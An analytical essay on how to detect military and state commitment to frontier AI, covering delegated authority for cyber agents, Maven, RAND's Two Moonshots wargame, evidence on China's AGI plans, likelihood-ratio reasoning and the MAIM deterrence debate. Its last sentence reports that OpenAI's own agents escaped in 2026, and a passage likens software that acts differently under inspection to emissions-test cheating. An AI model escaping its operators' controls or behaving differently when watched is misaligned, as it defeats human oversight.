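Delegated authority is permission for software to act without a person approving the action first. The argument for watching it is that delegating authority shows more commitment than installing software. Thousands of people can receive accounts on a new system while their commander makes decisions as before, but an officer who lets an agent disconnect computers on a live network, or attack an enemy's network, will have to answer for the damage if it makes a mistake.

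Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of militaries committed to using an agent in operations have installed it on a live network, compared with 70% of those still experimenting. Installation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If 40% of the committed militaries and 4% of the experimenters also let the agent act without approval, delegation has a likelihood ratio of 10. An analyst who began with a 10% estimate that a military was committed would raise it to about 13% after learning only of the installation, or to about 53% after learning only of the delegation.

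Maven is the best argument against relying on delegated authority to attack as a sign. US forces used it to strike thousands of targets while, so far as is publicly known, people still approved the strikes. Looking only for delegation would miss a military that weaponizes AI but keeps a person in charge of every decision, as well as one where that person approves whatever appears on the screen. At 340 targets a day, an average of one every four minutes, the quality of each review depends on how many people share the work, and the Pentagon has not disclosed that number.

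Delegation can also be old and harmless. Antivirus programs have long isolated suspicious files without human approval, and the US Navy's Phalanx guns, which defend ships against missiles, have had an automatic firing mode since the 1980s. The significance of delegation depends on which actions the software may take and against whom. An agent that may block an intruder in its own network has much less authority than one that may follow the intruder into someone else's network.

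Giving a frontier model control of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water supply, would delegate much more to it. As their operators describe them, none of the deployments above gives a model such control. GenAI.mil handles documents, Claude helped people plan and analyze, and Lexington's agents do not run on commercial frontier models. If a grid operator did adopt a frontier model, the important question would be whether the model could disconnect a town itself or only recommend that an engineer do so.

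The biggest practical difficulty is that outsiders often learn of an installation but seldom of a delegation. If they heard of only one delegation in ten, they would see the sign in 4% of the committed militaries in the example. Not seeing it would then be almost no evidence, with a ratio of 0.96. A documented delegation is a better sign than an installation, but analysts can't expect to have that evidence in most cases.

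### Where a change in authority might show

Rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may attack and by what means, would be the most direct evidence, but militaries usually keep them secret. The rules may also change quickly. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has suggested the Army might need a different threshold in wartime for letting agents act, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*. The Pentagon's published directive on autonomy in weapons would not necessarily reveal such a change, because its 2023 version excludes cyber capabilities.

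Insiders could learn more from records of how actions are approved. The Army's request for proposals for Project Griffin, its network-defense program, required an automated audit trail of every action an agent takes, DefenseScoop reports. An inspector with access to those records could see whether a person had approved each action and how long the decision took. A former senior defense official gave DefenseScoop an equivalent test for Maven, based on whether it only proposes targets for people to review or becomes the place where the military does its targeting. The official said the latter would be "a big deal".

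Doctrine, the written guidance on how forces should fight, is easier to obtain but tends to appear late. Probasco says the services don't really begin formal work on doctrine and training until a tool becomes a program of record, which for Maven happened years after its first use in combat. New doctrine is therefore a better guide to whether a practice will last than to when it began.

Training starts earlier and is easier to misread, because soldiers may practice with a tool just to find out whether it works. A team of Army cyber defenders had added AI to its exercises by February 2026, two months before Lexington existed (Hull, 2026, *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*). An exercise that tests commanders on when to let an agent act alone would be much stronger evidence of a plan to deploy, since the Army has little reason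 to teach that skill unless it expects commanders to use it.

The loss of a manual fallback is the hardest of these signs to fake, because a unit must give up a way of doing its job. The Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems across the military (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and he described its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). If Maven failed, these offices would have to rebuild the processes or systems they had given up.

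That replacement shows only deployment, because situation reports are not weapons. A targeting staff that no longer had enough people trained to select targets by hand would be evidence of a commitment to weaponize. Outsiders might notice this loss of skill in course lists, job descriptions and budgets for older systems. A military can reverse even this kind of loss if it has time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had become routine, and resumed in 2015 because officers worried about cyberattacks.

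### Staged demonstrations and hidden software changes

In March 2026 Stanley demonstrated Maven in a public video, taking a target from detection to a plan of attack in a few clicks. A former senior defense official called it an "extended Palantir commercial" and told DefenseScoop that viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The software was real and already in combat use, but the video left out the people who check a target and the lawyers and commanders who may reject it. An outsider could easily have concluded that the military had delegated authority to the software.

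Someone faking a capability can stage a demonstration by choosing an easy target, rehearsing the sequence or having a person secretly operate a supposedly autonomous system. Months of use by several units is harder to fake, especially if soldiers describe failures as well as successes. Viewers can also ask what happens when the data are wrong or the network connection drops, because presenters of a staged demonstration usually have no answer prepared.

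A military can also change what a software system is allowed to do without changing anything an outsider can see. An agent that waits for approval one day can act alone the next, with the same screen, server and contract. The Pentagon had a similar worry about its supplier Anthropic. The appeals court accepted that the company could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory send updates, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version already in place.

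Inspecting the software may not reveal how it behaves in use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. The equivalent for a military agent is to observe it in operations, which the adversary may be in the best position to do. If a network repeatedly shuts out intruders within two seconds, at every hour of the day, the intruders can infer that nobody is approving each response. The defender could hide this by adding a delay, but would then lose much of the speed it gained by delegating the decision.

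## How officials and analysts weigh mixed evidence

Officials usually have to judge several indicators at once, such as news of chips, travel rules, contracts and software. Some of this news is wrong, some of it repeats a single source, and officials may have to act before they know what a rival has decided. The threshold here for a real move is a commitment to deploy, meaning a government's decision to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a national project and use it.

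### The Two Moonshots exercise

The research organization RAND has used a game to study how American officials might respond to a Chinese decision to pursue AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players began with reports from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold that it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

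Games in this series last two hours and have 10 to 16 players, whom RAND chooses for their careers, experience and knowledge. The players advise the president on the crisis in a meeting led by a facilitator playing the national security advisor. At that size, six runs would have had between 60 and 96 players. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the series has drawn policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The mix can vary a great deal between runs. In a related exercise about rogue AI agents, described in another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), one group consisted entirely of current or former government officials, while another had one such official and 11 analysts.

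The players could not take the 12-month deadline at face value and saw that they would have to judge whether anyone could build AGI in that time. The American company's claim posed much the same problem. The doubts that Predd and colleagues summarize are about the technology, not about whether Beijing had really made its decision. Players also defined AGI differently, so they disagreed about how long the government had to respond.

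They wanted the government to know more about frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted it to be able to determine quickly whether the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and what kind. Girven's list of common requests includes credible checks on technical claims, a framework for dealing with leading AI companies, and the ability to analyze threats and act on them quickly.

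Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American developers, and some suggested giving those developers sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to respond to China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. All of them had read the same intelligence, so their disagreement seems to have been more about the effects of AGI than about China's actions.

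### What a scripted crisis can show

Girven says the aim of the games is "not prediction but preparedness". Officials can use such games to learn which questions they would ask in a crisis and which tools they would lack, while there is still time to prepare. The results can't show how likely China is to start such a program, because RAND's designers chose the budget and the deadline. A report from the think tank CNAS (2026) has a similar limit, because it assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and then examines the rivalry between the two countries.

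The six runs also can't show how much the intelligence changed anyone's mind, since every group received it. To measure that, RAND could give half the groups a weaker version, such as a speech with no budget behind it, and compare their recommendations. The players also never faced the consequences of a bad decision. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the center has now run hundreds of simulations, but repeating the same script would not solve these problems.

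The script also spared the players the hardest part of warning work. Grabo's analysts had to infer an invasion from trucks and ammunition, but RAND's players read that the Party had made a decision. Girven's summary instead has China "announce" the program, which would be different evidence in real life. Any government can announce a figure as posturing, but reliable intelligence about a private decision would make posturing much less likely.

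Players could still have checked the report against physical limits. At the American cost used earlier, about $38 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would pay for roughly 5 GW of computing, more than five times the estimated power of Colossus 2. That much power could run about 4 million H100-class chips, while researchers have attributed only 1.12 million frontier chips to China. Building costs in China may differ, and some of the money would go to salaries and research. Even so, an official could reasonably ask where the chips would come from, and doubt the deadline if nobody knew.

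### The case that China has a state AGI project

Outside the game, analysts have to argue from policy documents, spending and what companies say and do. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that AGI is a top-priority project of the Chinese Party-state. It traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, whose research aims included general AI models and theory. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted frontiers.

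Local governments then set up programs that used the term AGI. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and look for "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province helped host a competition that drew more than 300 teams, and Shanghai started its own AGI program in April 2025. That month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

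Many commentators read the AI+ plan as a sign that Beijing cares mainly about applications, but the Jamestown Foundation argues that research and adoption support each other. Widespread use brings growth and strengthens the Party's legitimacy, while advances in research give the state control over the technology. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba to turn the results into products.

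These documents show a lasting official interest in general AI, and an institute with staff and a budget is more than an announcement. But much of the case depends on interpretation. Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and Jamestown calls his 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. The argument is also hard to test because it counts both advanced research and ordinary adoption as parts of one AGI strategy. An order to put AI models into factories would support it about as well as a giant new computing cluster would.

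The number of official programs is not much help either. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, counted at least two national programs in China that openly aimed to achieve AGI, and no explicitly named one in the United States. Yet American companies were spending far more on frontier models. An ambition to lead in AI is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that, according to a US intelligence document, Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. China could try to do that with robots, exports and military software, without building AGI.

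### The evidence for other priorities

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue partly about how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which the Politburo called for developing in 2023. The phrase can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI. A later article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task, as opposed to specialized AI.

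The Skeptic's best evidence is about money and chips. When the industry ministry invited projects on "AGI", it asked for data centers with just 1,024 chips and put the subject in the same funding round as the metaverse. The Bank of China promised the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, or $28 billion a year. RAND's hypothetical one-year program would spend seven times that annual amount. Alibaba planned to invest about $17.5 billion a year in computing, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

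The Believer answers that China would build huge clusters if American export controls had not limited its supply of chips. The Skeptic replies that China gained more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each, but spread them over many smaller sites. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that the evidence might soon change.

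China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls on the country to "explore pathways" toward AGI. Because the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, that the term can no longer be dismissed as a translation problem. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still puts practical deployment first. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but have not made it the center of their plans.

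Qian also thinks foreigners look for the wrong terms. American developers expect AI to speed up its own improvement by writing code, while many leading Chinese researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) will require a body, so that a system can act in the physical world and learn from the results. Chinese laboratories may still be doing what Americans would recognize as a step toward AGI without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but described the work in terms of the government's adoption targets. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80% of its new code.

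The 2026 Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* names three things that Chinese companies compete over besides artificial general intelligence (AGI): making models that need less computing, attracting users by giving many of those models away, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. Brookings attributes this partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. It names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

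The commentary also notes that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favor Chinese chipmakers. This may be the best single piece of evidence against a crash program, because a government that wanted AGI within a year or two would have had good reason to let its laboratories buy every H200 they could get. The limits are consistent with a longer project that will run on Chinese chips, so they don't rule out AGI as a distant goal.

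### Observations that would separate the two views

American politicians want signs that could settle such questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a workshop at which Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed with experts what might warn of a shift to more general and autonomous AI. Speeches and plans do little to settle the dispute over China, because each side can interpret them to fit its own view. The Chinese government's choices about scarce resources are more informative.

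| Observation | If AGI is the state's top priority | If adoption comes first | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | The state gathers them into a few very large clusters | Companies and provinces keep them at many sites | ChinaTalk found them scattered and often underused in early 2025 |
| Imported chips | Laboratories may buy the best available | Officials limit imports to help Chinese chipmakers | Beijing limited imports of the H200 |
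| State money | One program gets a very large budget | Many industries share it | The Bank of China's plan covers the whole AI industry |
| Rules for developers | Leading laboratories get exemptions | Everyone waits for a license | Baidu waited months for approval to release its chatbot in 2023 |
| Use of computing | Laboratories turn customers away to free chips for research | Laboratories add capacity for customers | Companies do not publish the division |

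Large clusters would be strong evidence of a national project, especially if several competing companies gave up chips to fill them. The absence of such clusters is weaker evidence against one, because a government may want them but lack the chips. Beijing's decision on imports is less ambiguous, because it could have allowed more chips in and chose not to. ChinaTalk's test for a change was whether the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" and also changed their public tone.

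On the evidence so far, AGI is one of the Chinese state's aims, but there is little sign of a crash program to reach it. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Jamestown and Brookings could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree on whether to call China's effort an AGI project. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) reports that conference participants objected that the "AGI race" had no clear timeline, measure or theory of victory.

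### Combining several indicators

Likelihood ratios help an analyst find where such a disagreement lies. In this example, the state and all the figures are invented. An analyst starts by giving a national AGI project a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns that leading researchers have stopped publishing (a likelihood ratio of 3), that the government has restricted their travel (2), and that a ministry has invited bids for a large secret computing center (4).

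She may multiply the three ratios if the steps are independent, meaning that one step makes the others no more likely, whether or not there is a project:

(1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ÷ 19

Odds of 24 to 19 are a probability of about 56%, so she now thinks the project more likely than not.

However, a single order to protect technology secrets could have caused both the silence and the travel restrictions. If the order always produces both, the second adds no evidence once she knows of the first. She should then count only the factor of 3, which lowers her estimate to 39%. If the two steps are only loosely connected, her estimate should be between 39% and 56%.

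The call for bids may also be weaker evidence than she thought, because it could be a decoy. Its ratio of 4 is based on the assumption that 80% of states with a project issue one, compared with 20% of the others. If decoys raise the share among the others to 50%, the ratio falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6, and her estimate drops to about 20%.

| What the analyst assumes | Combined ratio | Chance of a project |
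|---|---|---|
| All three steps are independent | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | 56% |
| Silence and travel rules share one cause | 3 × 4 = 12 | 39% |
| They share one cause, and bluffers also invite bids | 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 | 20% |

An official who receives only a final percentage cannot tell which assumptions produced it, so he should ask whether any of the reports behind it share a cause or a source.

The final estimate also depends on the starting one. The combined ratio of 4.8 would raise an estimate of 1% to about 5% and an estimate of 20% to about 55%. Readers of Jamestown and Brookings could therefore agree on the weight of every new report and still reach very different estimates. Only evidence that is much more likely under one view than the other, such as a forced transfer of chips from rival companies, would bring them closer.

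### When a missing indicator says little

Suppose the analyst also looks for a huge new power supply, which 80% of real projects and 20% of other states would show, and finds none. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (20% divided by 80%). If she had put the chance of a project at 50%, she would lower it to 20%.

If real projects often hide their power supply, she might see it in only 40% of them. The ratio for not seeing it then rises to 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, and she should lower her estimate from 50% to only about 43%. Unreliable sources weakened the evidence less in the earlier example because they missed the step equally often in both groups. Concealment mainly affects real projects, so it also lowers the ratio for finding the power supply, from 4 to 2.

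Counting several missing steps may not make up for this, because a government that hides one step has probably decided to hide the others. If three missing steps each had a ratio of 0.75 and were independent, their combined ratio would be 0.42, which would cut her estimate from 50% to 30%. But suppose that half of real projects hide everything and the other half hide nothing, which still leaves a 40% chance of finding each step in a real project. All three steps would then be missing from about 50% of real projects and 51% of other states. That ratio is almost exactly 1, so three empty searches should barely change her estimate.

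An analyst can learn more from traces that are hard to hide, such as waste heat. RAND's hypothetical program would have to release about 5 GW of it. Finding no such heat is good evidence against a program of that size, but hardly any evidence against a small one.

### From a probability to a decision

An official has to decide how likely a project must be before acting against it, and that depends on the cost of each possible mistake. In the simplest case there are two choices, to attack the project or leave it alone. Attacking is worthwhile if the probability exceeds

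cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real project would be four times as bad as attacking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, which the analyst's last estimate just reaches. If a miss would be 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, which was her estimate before she had any evidence. A government that sees a rival's AGI as a threat to its survival could use this reasoning to justify an attack on suspicion alone. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, and it assumes that the attack would work. Still, it shows why the players in Two Moonshots could reach such different recommendations from the same reports.

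Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will reason in roughly this way about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A state that expected this response would have little reason to make the bid.

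MAIM depends on the kind of evidence weighed above because it threatens action against a project that is still under way, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could overlook.

Evidence of a real move to deploy or weaponize frontier AI is incomplete, indirect and open to bluffing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line that a nuclear attack provides. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, discusses a related plan in *Refining MAIM*, whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That plan also assumes that outsiders can detect a certain level of AI progress and stop it before it is too late.

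### Arnold's objection and the DeepSeek surprise

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that states could not see well enough for MAIM to work. In his example of a false alarm, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging ahead and sabotages it, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of a miss, American spies fail to learn of a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

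- States would watch chips, computing power and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms, model designs or use of data.
- A breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to confirm it and respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the work, which stretches intelligence agencies.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival, especially since the same spies could steal the technology.

Arnold's main evidence for the first point is DeepSeek's R1 model, which appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies needed for their frontier models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. An observer who ranked laboratories by their data centers would have underestimated the company. Arnold quotes the website The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations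 "professed to have been surprised". The website took this to suggest that intelligence agencies had not warned them.

That inference is plausible but indirect, since officials can ignore or forget a warning. DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, a few weeks earlier, and its founder had said publicly that the company was aiming for AGI. The surprise resembles CSET's oversight in Wuhan, where analysts paid too little attention to public evidence. The DeepSeek case supports Arnold's claim that chips are a poor measure of ability, but it isn't an example of a secret state project.

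Some officials instead treated poor visibility into China's progress as a reason to speed up. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), published two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, a member of a congressional commission on China said the United States should assume it needed to act decisively, rather than rely on intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than expected. A rival watching American data centers could take the resulting acceleration as a bid for dominance.

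### The proposers' answer

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that states might misjudge one another's progress and that this makes conflict more likely. But they argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because states already spy on each other's AI projects and would be tempted to sabotage a threatening one anyway. In their view, MAIM would add agreed warnings, gradual steps of escalation and, eventually, inspections. A state would use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival to stop before anyone considered a large one.

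They also propose watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. This is more specific than AGI, which they agree is too vague to serve as a red line. To the objection that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, they reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out.

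This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make a recursion easier to detect. A site's power use would not reveal one, and the Shanghai institute's work shows that a laboratory can describe a step toward one in quite different terms. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a new reason to hide its project. If that made real projects harder to see, rivals would have less reason to be reassured when a search found nothing, as in the change from 0.25 to 0.75.

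Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that protecting a project against sabotage would use up money and time that its developers need for research. They also want states to verify where chips are and to inspect data centers with the help of AI, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant governments to agree. If a rival refused to negotiate and fortified its laboratories despite several warnings, they would take that as ample confirmation of hostile intentions. Yet OpenAI isolated its networks and encrypted its models in 2026 after its own agents escaped, and a state that feared theft or sabotage would have reason to do the same.
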